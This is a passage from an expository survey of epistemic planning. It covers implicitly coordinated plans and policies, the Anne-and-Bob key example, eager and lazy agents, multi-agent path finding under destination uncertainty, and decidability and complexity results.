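3. By equivalence (1), a₁ is applicable in s, and Y(a₂, …, aₙ) is true in s ⊗ a₁.
4. By assumption, (a₂, …, aₙ) is then a standard sequential plan from s ⊗ a₁. Together with the applicability of a₁, this makes the whole sequence a standard sequential plan from s.

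The converse is false, as the key example shows. The sequence (try-take) is a standard sequential plan from s, but K_Bob((try-take))h is false in s. The sequence in which Anne places the key unseen and Bob then lifts the mat also fails the knowledge condition, although both know at the start that it would succeed.

Step 2 depends on knowledge being true, so the proof does not carry over to beliefs, which can be mistaken. For example, Bob's belief about where the key is becomes false when a neighbour moves it to a flowerpot. *Towards Implicit Coordination Planning with Knowledge and Belief* (Pieper, Engesser and Nebel, 2025) addresses the extension to belief.

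The definition also ensures that the owner of the last action knows afterwards that the goal is true. Every action must be local for its owner, so the owner's test has already covered every outcome it considers possible after acting. Other agents, like Anne with her spare key, may not know that the goal is true and may go on acting. Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore accept only goals of the form Cφ, which require φ to become common knowledge. They describe a service robot that helps a person look for her glasses by following a fixed plan to locate them and announce where they are. If she finds them first, the robot may end up telling her that they are in her hands. When public announcements are available, an agent that knows the goal is true can make this common knowledge by announcing it.

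### Searching with a shift before every action

A program searching for such plans needs a way to test them one step at a time, and the rule for perspective shifts provides it. By this rule, K_i((a))φ is true in s exactly when ((a))φ is true in s^i, which by equivalence (1) holds exactly when a is applicable in s^i and φ is true in s^i ⊗ a. Taking φ to be the formula for the rest of the sequence gives the proposition of Engesser and colleagues that a non-empty sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan from s exactly when its first action a₁ is applicable in s^i, where i is the owner of a₁, and the remaining actions are an implicitly coordinated plan from s^i ⊗ a₁.

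The stricter test adds only one step to the standard test, which is to shift to the owner's local state before each update, so it goes from s to s^i ⊗ a instead of s ⊗ a. A breadth-first search then runs as follows.

1. If the goal is true in the initial state, return the empty sequence. Otherwise put the initial state in a queue, together with the empty sequence.
2. Take the first state s from the queue. For each available action a, shift s to the local state of a's owner i.
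3. If a is not applicable in s^i, discard it. Otherwise compute s^i ⊗ a and add a to the end of the sequence.
4. If the goal is true in the new state, return the sequence. If not, put the new state at the back of the queue with its sequence, and go on.

The queue ensures that the program examines every sequence of two actions before any of three, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. If no plan exists, the search may never stop, because the number of different states can be infinite.

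For the key example, Engesser and colleagues add a second action, announce, which Anne owns. It is the public announcement of m and has a single event, here called g. The search starts from s, where w is designated and v is not.

Of the one-step sequences, try-take is applicable from Bob's local state but, as before, does not guarantee him the key. For announce, the program shifts to Anne's perspective, which leaves s unchanged, and the update then removes v. Bob still does not have the key, so announce does not achieve the goal either, and the program adds both resulting states to the queue.

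Of the two-step sequences, only (announce, try-take) succeeds. The sequence (try-take, try-take) still leaves Bob without a key in one designated world. In (try-take, announce), the announcement is not applicable because there is no longer a key under the mat in either world. In (announce, announce), the second announcement changes nothing.

| Step | Worlds left in the model | Designated |
|---|---|---|
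| Start | w: the key is under the mat; v: it is not | w |
| Shift to Anne | w and v | w |
| Apply announce | (w, g): the key is under the mat | (w, g) |
| Shift to Bob | (w, g) | (w, g) |
| Apply try-take | ((w, g), e): Bob has the key | ((w, g), e) |

The formula K_Anne((announce))K_Bob((try-take))h is therefore true in s. Anne knows that she can tell Bob where the key is and that he will then know his attempt will succeed.

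The order of the steps is essential. An applicable action has at least one outcome at every designated world, so it can't remove any of them. Anne's announcement can remove v only because v is not yet designated when she speaks. Once a shift to Bob has designated v, every later step has to work from v too.

In the classical encoding, one could delete the phone call from any plan and still have a plan. Here the sequence fails without the call, so even the shortest plan has to include it. If Anne starts with the key in her hands, the shortest standard plan is for her to place it under the mat and let Bob try, while the shortest implicitly coordinated plan has the call between those two steps. The call cannot come first, because its precondition is that the key is under the mat.

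Anne has some choice in what she tells Bob. Her message must be something she knows, and it must rule out every world Bob considers possible in which his attempt would fail. In the version of the story in *Epistemic Planning Tutorial* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2020), Bob cannot tell whether the key is under the mat or in the flower bed, so telling him that it is not in the flower bed would work as well as telling him that it is under the mat. The tutorial also gives a repair that needs no message, in which Bob looks to see where the key is and then takes it from there. That plan has to branch, because his last action depends on what he sees.

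With the five boxes by the door, an announcement shortens an existing plan. Opening all five boxes in turn is an implicitly coordinated plan, since Bob knows at every step that he will have the key by the end. If Anne can announce which box holds the key, the search finds a two-step plan of making the announcement and then opening box 3. No single action is enough, so this is a shortest plan. With only two boxes, the announcement would not shorten the plan in the worst case, because telling Bob and opening one box takes two actions, as does opening both.

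Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann tested a similar task on a robot. The robot and a person are each looking for a particular cube. Four closed boxes contain four cubes, and the robot and the person can each reach two boxes. The planner treats an announcement like any other action. In the solution it found, the robot looks into both of its boxes and, if the person's cube is in one of them, announces where it is. The robot does not mention any other cubes, since that would not help reach the goal.

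### A letter that only one agent can plan for

In the key example, Anne can verify the plan from the start, and Bob can verify it after her call. The letter example of Engesser and colleagues shows that a plan can still work when several agents cannot verify it at the start. Suppose agent 1's letter is for agent 3, so agent 2 has to pass it on.

The initial state has two worlds, one in which the letter is for agent 2 and one in which it is for agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 cannot tell these worlds apart, but agent 1 can. Only the second world is designated in the global state. The action a₁₂, in which agent 1 hands the letter to agent 2, has one event for each possible addressee. Only agent 2, who reads the envelope, can tell the two events apart. The action a₂₃ works in the same way, with agent 3 as the reader.

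The sequence (a₁₂, a₂₃) is an implicitly coordinated plan if K₁((a₁₂))K₂((a₂₃))γ is true. The table gives the designated worlds when the test starts from different local states.

| Stage | Test from agent 1's local state | Test from agent 2's or agent 3's local state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agent 1 has the letter, for 3 | Agent 1 has the letter, for 2 or for 3 |
| After a₁₂ | Agent 2 has the letter, for 3 | Agent 2 has the letter, for 2 or for 3 |
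| After a₂₃ | Agent 3 has the letter, for 3 | Agent 3 has the letter, for 2 or for 3 |
| Is the goal true? | Yes | No, not if it is for 2 |

In the left-hand column, shifting to agent 2's perspective before the second handover adds no designated world, because agent 2 has read the name by then and has ruled out the other case. In the right-hand column, both cases are designated from the start and remain so. If the letter is for agent 2, the second handover takes it away from agent 2. The sequence is therefore an implicitly coordinated plan for agent 1 but not for agents 2 and 3.

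Once agent 1 has handed over the letter, agent 2 considers only one world possible, and from there the one-step sequence (a₂₃) passes the test. Agent 2 can find this step without knowing about the plan. Agent 3 does not know whom the letter is for, but has no action in the plan and so never has to verify anything.

This holds for all implicitly coordinated plans. Step 3 of the proof above shows that Y(a₂, …, aₙ) is true in s ⊗ a₁. This formula begins with the knowledge operator of the owner of a₂, so that agent knows on its turn that the rest of the sequence will work. The same argument applies to the owner of a₃ after the second action, and so on to the end. Requiring every agent to be able to verify the plan at the start would rule out the letter plan, even though each agent in it has the information it needs when it acts.

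Agent 1 did not have to announce anything either, because the handover itself informed agent 2. Engesser and colleagues stress that a purely physical action can communicate in this way. If the envelope were blank, agent 2 would still consider both cases possible after the handover, and the search would have to add a message from agent 1.

*Collective Counterfactual Planning* has a related example in which the obstacle is what an agent can represent. Two agents have to move a point to a target, and each sees only one of the point's two coordinates. The second agent's coordinate is already correct, so it sees nothing to do. The first agent's move corrects its own coordinate but slightly disturbs the other, and only then does the second agent see a problem it can solve. Agent 2 in the letter example also cannot plan its step until agent 1 has acted, but it was missing a fact that it could learn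 from the envelope.

### Why Anne does not simply send Bob the plan

Anne would still have to reason about Bob's perspective if she sent him the list of actions. Sending the list is also an action, so it belongs in the plan and has to pass the same test as the other steps. Anne must be able to send it, and Bob must understand and trust it. If he then carried out his steps as instructed, a standard sequential plan would be enough, as it is for robots that obey a central planner.

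Sometimes no such action is available. In one task that Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann gave their robot, it and a person must pass each other on a small grid whose cells each hold only one of them. Each knows only its own destination and they cannot communicate, so neither can write a plan that is certain to suit both. In other cases, communication is possible but detailed instructions would be inconvenient. In *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, Bolander and colleagues expect implicit coordination to help people who work with robots in such cases.

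Suppose Anne sends Bob a text that he may never receive. The action then has a second designated event, in which nothing reaches him and nothing changes. After the update, Anne's local state includes a designated world in which Bob knows no more than before, and shifting to his perspective brings back the possibility that there is no key under the mat. The text followed by the attempt is therefore not an implicitly coordinated plan, whether the text gives the key's location or a complete list of instructions.

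Bob also has to understand the message as Anne intends it. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) treats informing and requesting as planning operators, with preconditions and effects on what speaker and hearer believe about each other. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that an act communicates something only if the other person recognises the intention behind it. For example, someone who says their toe is turning blue has asked you to get off it only if you realise that this is what they want. A careful speaker therefore has to work out how the hearer will take the words, which again requires reasoning from the hearer's perspective.

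Trust is the most interesting condition, because one can express it in the model. Suppose Anne's message is "try the mat", she sends it only if she knows that this will get Bob the key, and Bob knows this about her. The message is then a public event with the precondition K_Anne((try-take))h. This formula is true at w, where Anne knows that the key is under the mat, and false at v, where there is no key to find. The update removes v and keeps w, as if she had announced the key's location. Bob can follow the instruction with confidence because he can infer from it where the key is.

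Now suppose Bob thinks she might send the message in any case, perhaps because she wrote it before leaving and may have forgotten the key. The event then has no restrictive precondition, so both worlds remain possible and he knows no more than before. He may still do as she asks, but he does not know that it will work.

The models of knowledge used so far also leave out lies, since an announcement is applicable only if its content is true. Cohen and Perrault point out that a successful lie takes three levels of belief, because the liar has to believe that the hearer believes that the liar believes the false statement. A hearer who concludes that the speaker has lied needs four levels.

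If Anne hands over her plan and Bob accepts it, they have settled who will do what, and the definition cannot replace that agreement. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues note in their tutorial that an implicitly coordinated plan ensures that the next agent knows it can do what the planner expects and that this will bring the goal closer. It does not ensure that the agent intends to do it.

Even a team that starts with shared plans can come to disagree about which plans are still possible. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) presents Epistemic Pike, an execution algorithm for such cases. An agent that uses it adapts its actions to those of the others and communicates when their beliefs about the feasible plans differ. In *Collective Counterfactual Planning*, agents consent only to the individual steps they have to carry out,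 never to the whole plan. After Anne's call, Bob knows that the key is under the mat and that he can use it to get in, but he may still prefer to wait for a neighbour to open the door.

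## When the plan must branch or the agents plan separately

In the letter example, agent 2 cannot verify agent 1's plan at the start, and no other fixed sequence of handovers works in both cases that agent 2 considers possible. Any given sequence leaves the letter with the same agent in both cases, but the goal requires it to be with agent 2 in one and agent 3 in the other.

Agent 2 can still plan to wait for the letter, read the name on the envelope and pass the letter on only if it is for agent 3. This plan has to branch because what agent 2 does depends on something it does not yet know.

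### Policies and their three requirements

Engesser and colleagues represent branching plans as policies, which assign actions to states. Agent 2's policy is as follows.

| Who has the letter | If it is for agent 2 | If it is for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 1 hands it to agent 2 | Agent 1 hands it to agent 2 |
| Agent 2 | Nothing, because the goal is true | Agent 2 hands it to agent 3 |

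While agent 1 has the letter, agent 2 cannot tell which column applies, but it does not have to act until it has read the envelope. Agent 3 can also verify this policy from the start, since the policy covers both cases and gives agent 3 nothing to do.

Formally, a policy π assigns a set of actions, possibly empty, to each global state. It must meet three requirements:

- **Knowledge of preconditions.** If π assigns an action to a state, the action's owner knows there that the action is applicable.
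- **Per-agent determinism.** In any state, π assigns at most one action to each agent.
- **Uniformity.** If π assigns an action to a state, it assigns the same action to every state that the action's owner cannot tell apart from it.

Uniformity rules out instructions that an agent could not follow. Suppose Bob knows that the key is either under the mat or in the flower bed. The instruction "lift the mat if the key is under it, otherwise search the flower bed" violates uniformity, because Bob cannot tell the two situations apart when he arrives. He can follow the instruction "lift the mat, and if there is no key, search the flower bed", because lifting the mat shows him whether the key is there.

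A policy may assign actions to two different agents in the same state, and uniformity can require this. One agent may have to act because it cannot tell the actual state from another in which its action is needed, while a second agent has to act because it cannot rule out a different state in which its own action is needed.

Engesser and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind is equivalent to giving each agent its own set of rules, which assign the agent's actions to its local states. Each agent can therefore follow its part using only what it knows.

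In a harder version of the letter task, the agent holding the letter can check whether the letter is for them, but if it is not, they do not learn who the addressee is. Agents may pass on only letters that are not for them. The policy then has to branch at every check. In the worst case, the letter passes through every other agent before it reaches the addressee.

### Which outcomes a policy must cover

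A strong policy guarantees the goal. It must be finite and assign an action to every initial state in which the goal is not yet true. It must also be closed, which means that after every action it prescribes, either the goal is true or the policy prescribes something further. To check this, one needs to know which states can follow an action. Engesser and colleagues define two successor functions for this purpose:

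- The centralized function σ_cen(s, a) gives the global states contained in s ⊗ a, one for each designated world.
- The perspective-sensitive function σ_ps(s, a) gives the global states contained in s^i ⊗ a, where i is the owner of a.

In the original key example, the centralized function gives one successor state for Bob's attempt to take the key, and in that state he has the key. The perspective-sensitive function adds a state in which he finds nothing. With try-take as the only action, Bob can do nothing useful in that second state, so the policy is not closed.

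The perspective-sensitive function never gives fewer successors than the centralized one. A policy that is closed under it must cover every outcome the acting agent thinks might happen, as well as every outcome that can actually happen. *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning* uses this connection between perspectives and outcomes to represent the move to another agent's perspective as an action with an uncertain outcome, in a simpler setting where actions never make the agents more uncertain.

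Uniformity has much the same effect as the perspective-sensitive function. If a policy has Bob try the mat when the key is there, uniformity requires that he also try it when the key is not there. Closedness applies to every state in the policy, so even under the centralized function the policy must cover the case in which he finds nothing. Read literally, the definitions of Engesser and colleagues therefore give the same strong policies with either function. The functions give different results for a controller who sees everything and gives orders, because uniformity does not constrain such a controller. In their 2018 paper, Bolander and colleagues use only the centralized function and derive implicit coordination from uniformity.

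At every point before agents following a strong policy reach the goal, at least one of them has an action to perform and can verify from its own local state that the policy will succeed.

### Agents who each follow their own policy

This guarantee assumes that everyone follows the same policy. Agents that plan separately may each find a correct policy, but those policies may not work together. Engesser and colleagues warned in 2017 that such agents could keep acting and replanning without ever reaching the goal. Bolander and colleagues then studied which kinds of agents avoid this.

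In their model, each agent follows a strong policy that covers every state it initially considers possible. The policy also covers states that arise when others act unexpectedly, as long as the task is still solvable from there. When several agents want to act, any of them may go first. Under these conditions, the agents never reach a state for which one of them has no plan, but they can still fail in two ways.

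Lazy agents use their own actions only when they must. In the earlier example, where either of two agents can reach the goal with a single action, if both are lazy, each waits for the other. Bolander and colleagues call this a deadlock, meaning that the goal is not yet true, at least one agent has a plan for reaching it, and every agent's plan leaves the next step to someone else.

**Eager agents** act whenever a strong policy allows them to, which rules out deadlocks. If agent 1's policy leaves the next step to agent 2, then some strong policy has agent 2 acting now. Since agent 2 is eager, its own policy does too.

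But eager agents can undo each other's work. Bolander and colleagues describe a row of five cells with a chess piece in the middle. Agent 1 can only move it left, and agent 2 can only move it right, one cell at a time. The goal is for the piece to reach either end, and both agents can see everything. Agent 1 moves the piece left, agent 2 moves it back, and this can go on forever. Both agents have a correct plan throughout, since either could get the piece to its end of the row if the other left it alone.

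**Optimally eager agents** consider only the policies whose longest possible execution has the fewest actions. Among these, they prefer policies in which they act themselves. The table shows which agents want to move the piece.

| Piece in cell | Moves to cell 1 | Moves to cell 5 | Eager agents who want to move it | Optimally eager agents who want to move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Both | Agent 1 |
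| 3 | 2 | 2 | Both | Both |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Both | Agent 2 |

From the middle cell, whichever agent goes first determines which way the piece moves. If agent 1 moves the piece to cell 2, agent 2 sees that the left end is now closer and lets agent 1 finish.

Bolander and colleagues prove that optimally eager agents always succeed if they all have the same information and the task is solvable. Such agents agree on the cost of reaching the goal from any state. Every action lowers this cost by at least one, and because the agents are eager, one of them always acts until the goal is reached.

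### When the agents know different things

Agents with different information may disagree about how many moves a plan could take. Suppose the piece is in cell 3, but agent 1 thinks it may be in cell 3 or 4, and agent 2 thinks it may be in cell 2 or 3. Agent 1 calculates that moving right takes at most two moves and moving left at most three. Agent 2 calculates the reverse. Each prefers the plan in which the other moves the piece, so neither acts.

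Bolander and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost of each action from the perspective of its owner:

κ(s) = 1 + the largest κ(s′) for any action a in π(s) and any s′ in σ_ps(s, a)

The cost is zero if the policy assigns no action to s. The extra states in the perspective-sensitive successor function now count towards the cost. Moving left costs three because agent 1, who makes that move, thinks the piece may be in cell 4. Moving right also costs three because agent 2 thinks the piece may be in cell 2, so both eager agents want to act. If agent 1 goes first, moving left then costs two while moving right still costs three, so agent 2 does not interfere.

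This measure prevents deadlocks between optimally eager agents in general, but it does not prevent endless executions. In another version of the task, cells 1 and 5 are both targets, and the piece has to reach one of them. Both agents can see that the piece is in cell 3, but agent 1 knows only that cell 1 is a target, and agent 2 knows only that cell 5 is one. (The goal formula printed in the paper requires the piece to be on both targets at once, but the argument needs only the weaker goal.) Agent 1 can be sure of success only by moving left, and agent 2 only by moving right, so they move the piece back and forth as before.

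Even if agent 1 happened to move twice in a row and the piece reached cell 1, agent 2 would not know that cell 1 was a target and, following its policy, would move the piece away again.

Each agent has only one action it can rely on in each state, so making the agents lazier, more eager or better at finding short plans does not change the outcome. Bolander and colleagues conclude that for any group of at least two agents, whatever their types, there is a solvable task in which separate planning can fail.

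### Two robots with private targets

Agents with different information can still succeed. In the main example of Bolander and colleagues, two robots share a small map in which cells 1, 2 and 3 form a row and cell 4 is attached to cell 2. A square robot starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 3. A round robot starts in cell 3 and must reach cell 2. Each cell holds only one robot at a time.

If both robots know both targets, five moves are enough. The round robot goes through cell 2 into cell 4, the square robot goes through cell 2 to cell 3, and the round robot returns to cell 2.

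Suppose each robot is certain only of its own target. The round robot knows that the square robot is heading for cell 3 or cell 4, and the square robot knows that the round robot is heading for cell 1 or cell 2. If the round robot stepped aside into cell 4, it might be standing on the square robot's target. In Bolander and colleagues' policy, the square robot moves first instead.

| Robot | Moves | What this achieves |
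|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 → 2 → 4 | The round robot can pass |
| Round | 3 → 2 → 1 | The square robot can reach both of its possible targets |
| Square | 4 → 2 → 3, then announces that it has arrived | The round robot knows that the square robot is finished |
| Round | 1 → 2, then announces that it has arrived | Both robots know that the goal is true |

This takes seven moves, not counting the announcements. Two of them are needed only because of the missing information. The round robot has to go all the way to cell 1 because that is the only cell from which it can be sure that the square robot will be able to reach its target.

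A robot can announce its arrival by, for example, visibly powering down. Without the announcement, the round robot would see the square robot in cell 3 but would not know whether it had arrived or still had to get to cell 4. If the square robot still had to get to cell 4, the round robot would block its way by moving to cell 2. The round robot therefore would not know that its last move achieves the goal, and an implicitly coordinated policy requires it to know this. The announcement serves the same purpose as Anne's phone call to Bob.

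### Finding a way on larger maps

*Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) extends the robot example to any number of agents and any map. Each agent knows its own destination, and everyone knows which destinations are possible for each agent. No two agents share a possible destination. The agents see each other move but can communicate only by announcing that they have arrived, after which they may not move again.

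Plans in this setting depend on situations that Nebel and colleagues call stepping stones. A situation is a stepping stone for an agent if the agent can reach any of its possible destinations without others having to move, and the rest of the task remains solvable whichever destination is the real one. In the two-robot example, the round robot creates a stepping stone for the square robot by moving to cell 1. Nebel and colleagues prove that a solvable task always has a plan that branches only at stepping stones, so the longest branch need be no longer than a polynomial in the number of cells.

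Only one agent needs to find a plan at the start. In one of their examples, three agents stand in a narrow corridor. One cannot find a plan because, for all it knows, the other two have destinations that make the task unsolvable. But each of the other two knows its own destination and can find a plan. Once one of those two reaches its destination and announces its arrival, all three can work out the rest.

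Optimally eager agents can fail in this more specialised setting too. Nebel and colleagues construct a map on which two such agents may be back where they started after four moves. On each move, the acting agent follows a plan with the lowest possible cost, and these costs are 14, 10, 14 and 13. If the agents shared their information, the cost would fall with every action. Here it rises from 10 to 14 because the next agent to move has different information and calculates the cost afresh.

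Nebel and colleagues solve this problem with conservative agents. When another agent makes an unexpected move, a conservative agent replans from the initial situation and considers only plans that begin with the moves already made. No plan may return to an earlier situation, so the agents cannot loop. If they are also eager, they always reach the goal when the task is solvable.

However, they may take a very long time. Suppose ten agents are each on their own track, one move from their destination. Ten moves would be enough, but eager agents who do not look for short plans may move back and forth until they have gone through all 1,024 possible arrangements.

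Agents who are conservative and optimally eager avoid this as well. They always succeed, and the number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of cells. Once one agent has moved, the others must find plans that begin with its move, which they have to consider from its perspective. From that perspective their own destinations are uncertain, so they set aside what they privately know and arrive at the same cost. After that, replanning never increases the cost. The agents have to remember all the moves since the start, whereas the policies of Bolander and colleagues depend only on the current state.

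### Drawing conclusions from other agents' moves

Even conservative agents use past moves only to restrict their own plans, not to infer why another agent moved as it did. In the two-robot example, the square robot passes through cell 4 on its way to cell 3. If cell 4 were its target, it would have had no reason to leave, so an attentive round robot could work out where it was going without an announcement. In the five-cell row, when agent 1 first moves the piece left, agent 2 could likewise conclude that the left end must be a target and stop moving the piece back. Bolander and colleagues suggest both inferences as a topic for future work.

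In *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel develops the idea with a task that cannot be solved without such inferences. Cells 1 to 5 form a row, and cell 6 is attached to cell 3. A square agent starts in cell 2, and its destination is either cell 1 or cell 4. A round agent starts in cell 4, and its destination is either cell 2 or cell 5. Each agent knows its own destination but not the other's. The square agent's actual destination is cell 4, and the round agent's is cell 2.

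The square agent can move out of the way into cell 6. The round agent can then reach either of its destinations, but if it stops in cell 2, it blocks the way to cell 1, which might be where the square agent wants to go. So the round agent cannot be sure from this alone that the task will succeed. But it can infer the square agent's destination. If the square agent had wanted to reach cell 1, it would have gone there directly and announced its arrival. Since it went to cell 6 instead, its destination must be cell 4, and the round agent can safely move to cell 2.

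Nebel generalises this into a rule. For each possible destination of the agent that has moved, the observers compare the shortest plan that includes the observed moves with the shortest plan without them, and rule out the destination if the observed moves make the plan longer. If no plan exists without these moves, its length counts as infinite, so the destination remains possible. Everyone can make the same comparison, so the conclusion becomes common knowledge.

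The rule is safe only if all the agents choose shortest plans at every stage and reason to the same depth. If the round agent does not recognise the move to cell 6 as a signal, the square agent's plan may fail. Sometimes an agent can inform the others only by staying where it is, but they cannot tell whether it chose to stay or has not yet had its turn. Nebel therefore proposes a visible "wait" action with its own cost.

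*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026) applies a related inference to mobile robots that cannot communicate. A team has to find a task at an unknown location, and in the main example all three robots are needed to complete it. Each robot predicts where the others will go and where the others expect it to be. If a robot appears somewhere unexpected, a robot that sees it there and has not found the task concludes that the other has probably found it.

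In one simulation, a blue robot finds the task and expects the red robot to take longer to get there than the green one, so it goes to fetch red. Green then finds the task by itself, works out that blue has probably been there already and gone to fetch red, and so waits. In simulations and physical experiments, this approach consistently completed tasks faster than a baseline in which robots reasoned about the others but not about the others' beliefs.

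The robots cannot be certain of their conclusions, so each one keeps a probability for every combination of robots that might have found the task, updates these probabilities after each observation and acts on the most likely combination. If a robot leaves its expected path to avoid an obstacle that the others do not know about, they could wrongly conclude that it has found the task. Reasoner and Bezzo reduce this risk by having the robot steer back towards where it believes the others expect it to be.

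*EpiAgent* (2026) trains language-model agents to form beliefs from their interactions and rewards them for how well their hypotheses explain what they observe next. In a test with the same trained model, agents that planned with these beliefs earned more than those that planned with random ones, in both environments and both roles. The inferred beliefs were imperfect, and more accurate ones could bring further gains.

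## Finding and checking plans by computer

The examples so far are small enough to work through by hand, but larger tasks need a program, either to check a given sequence of actions or to search for a plan. Classical plans are easy to check but hard to find. With epistemic states, checking can also take a lot of computation, and no program can determine for every task whether a plan exists.

### The cost of checking a sequence

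A program checks a sequence of n actions by carrying out n updates. Every model is finite, so the check always ends. In a classical task the check is also fast, because a state is a list of truth values for a fixed set of facts and never grows.

An action with two events can double the number of worlds in an epistemic state, so 20 such actions can turn one world into more than a million. In general, a model with |W| worlds can have up to |W| · |E|ⁿ worlds after n actions with |E| events each.

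Private actions are a common cause of growth in the number of worlds. In one of Burigana and Fabiano's blocks examples, the state has two worlds, and the left-hand agent moves a block while the other two agents are not looking. The action has one event for the move and another, called nil, in which nothing happens. The other two agents consider only nil possible. Since nil can happen in any world, the update copies the old state into the new one and adds a world in which the block has moved, for a total of three worlds.

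Many of the extra worlds may be redundant. Suppose someone shakes a closed box with a coin in it 20 times, and nobody looks inside. The updates produce over a million worlds, at least one for each series of heads and tails, but only the last result matters. All the heads-up worlds have the same facts and the same links, as do all the tails-up worlds. Logicians call such worlds bisimilar, and a program can merge them, here into two worlds, without changing the truth of any formula. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, points out that merging them also does not change which sequences are plans.

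Merging doesn't help when the worlds really differ. In the two generals problem, each successful trip by the messenger adds a level of knowledge, so no state is equivalent to an earlier one.

A program can also avoid building the large model. Each world that exists after n actions corresponds to one original world and a list of n events, so the program can work out which facts hold there by going through the list. It can visit these worlds one at a time, which saves a lot of memory, but the check may still take very long.

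Checking whether a sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan costs little more, because the additional perspective shifts change only the designated worlds.

### The search for a plan

A classical task with n basic facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a search that skips the states it has already visited must end. A shortest plan can still have up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can do it using memory polynomial in the size of the task, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory can be translated into a planning task. Roughly speaking, polynomial memory is enough because the program can try out a plan one action at a time and store only the current state and the number of steps so far.

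With epistemic states, a breadth-first search may run forever if there is no plan. Bolander and Andersen's 2011 proof implies that no method can avoid this in general, and researchers have since tried to find out which features of a task cause it.

In *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015), Bolander classified the results known at the time by how an action's events are linked and by what its preconditions and effects may contain.

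| Links between an action's events | Preconditions on physical facts, no physical effects | Preconditions on physical facts, physical effects | Preconditions on knowledge, physical effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |
| Chain | NP-complete | Open | Open |
| Tree | PSPACE-complete | Open | Open |
| Any graph | In EXPSPACE | Decidable, with no elementary bound known | Undecidable |

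Complexity grows towards the bottom right. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and EXPSPACE contains those a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. "No elementary bound" means that the running time of the known method can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials.

The top-left entry covers public announcements of physical facts, such as Anne's phone call. An announcement can only remove worlds, and one that removes none changes nothing, so a plan never needs more announcements than there are worlds. The problem is in NP because a program could guess a plan this short and check it quickly.

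### Undecidable with very simple actions

The modal depth of a formula is the number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. "Bob knows the key is under the mat" has depth 1, and "Anne knows that Bob knows it" has depth 2. Earlier work had shown that plan existence is undecidable for preconditions of depth 2, even if actions change no physical facts, and for preconditions of depth 1 if actions can change physical facts. Plan existence is decidable if preconditions and effects mention only physical facts. The case of depth 1 without physical effects was still open.

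Achilleos proved in April 2026 that planning is also undecidable when actions only pass on information and their preconditions go no further than what one agent knows about the physical facts. No general method can therefore determine, for every such task, whether a plan exists. The proof covers two or more agents and holds for both knowledge and belief.

The proof translates a well-known undecidable puzzle, Post's Correspondence Problem, into planning tasks. The puzzle consists of several types of block, each with a string of zeros and ones on its top half and another on its bottom half. The question is whether one can lay blocks in a row, using each type as often as one likes, so that the top and bottom halves spell the same string. Take these three types:

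| Block | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The row A, C, B, C is a match, because both halves spell 101110011. No program can decide, for every set of blocks, whether a match exists.

In the corresponding planning task, the epistemic state contains two paths of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom string. A plan has two stages.

1. In the first stage, there is one action for each type of block. Applying it adds the block's top string to the end of the first path and its bottom string to the end of the second.
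2. A further action ends the first stage by removing a marker world. No more blocks can be added after that.
3. In the second stage, each action removes a zero from the ends of both paths, or a one from both. If the last symbols differ, another marker disappears and the plan has failed.
4. The goal is true if both paths have shrunk back to their starting point without a failure.

A plan therefore exists exactly if the blocks have a match. A program that could decide whether a plan exists could also decide whether the blocks have a match, and no such program can exist. Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because they only need to test whether a path has ended, and the links from a world to its immediate neighbours show whether another symbol follows.

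The construction relies on actions that make the state grow. To lengthen a path, an action has to turn one world into several, so several of its events must be possible in the same world. Achilleos concludes that the modal depth of preconditions is probably the wrong measure of how hard a task is.

Whether a plan exists is also undecidable for a single agent if the agent lacks negative introspection, meaning that it does not always know what it does not know. If the agent has negative introspection and actions change no physical facts, the problem is NP-complete, because every action then only removes possible worlds and the argument for public announcements applies again.

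The problem is at least as hard as any other in NP because a plan can encode the choice of truth values for a logical formula. Take the question of whether (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p can be true. The initial state has a designated world where neither p nor q is true, one where only p is true and one where only q is true, and the agent cannot tell them apart. One action removes the p world and another removes the q world. The goal is the formula with each letter replaced by "the agent considers it possible", so the agent must consider p or q possible, but not p. Removing the p world achieves this, and the remaining worlds give the truth values that make the formula true.

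### Restrictions that make the search end

Several restrictions guarantee that a program can always decide whether a standard plan exists.

| Restriction | Why the question becomes decidable |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects mention only physical facts | The states may grow without limit, but they have a finite description |
| No two events of an action can happen in the same world | The number of worlds never grows, so there are finitely many states |
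| Plans may have at most a given number of steps | There are finitely many sequences to try |
| One agent with negative introspection, and actions without physical effects | Every useful action removes a world |

Actions that meet the condition in the second row are called separable. Bob's attempt to take the key is separable, but Anne's action of placing it unseen is not. But the preconditions in the key story involve only physical facts, so the first row covers the whole story.

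A planner can also consider only b levels of nested knowledge, such as "someone knows that someone knows". It then treats two states as the same when no formula of depth b or less distinguishes them, which leaves finitely many states if there are finitely many facts and agents. The planner can start with a small b and raise it until it finds a plan, though the worst-case running time rises very steeply with each level.

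These results concern whether a standard plan exists. When agents choose their own actions based on what they know, physical preconditions and effects are no longer enough, as Maubert and colleagues showed in their work on reachability games.

### Cards and letters: experiments from 2017

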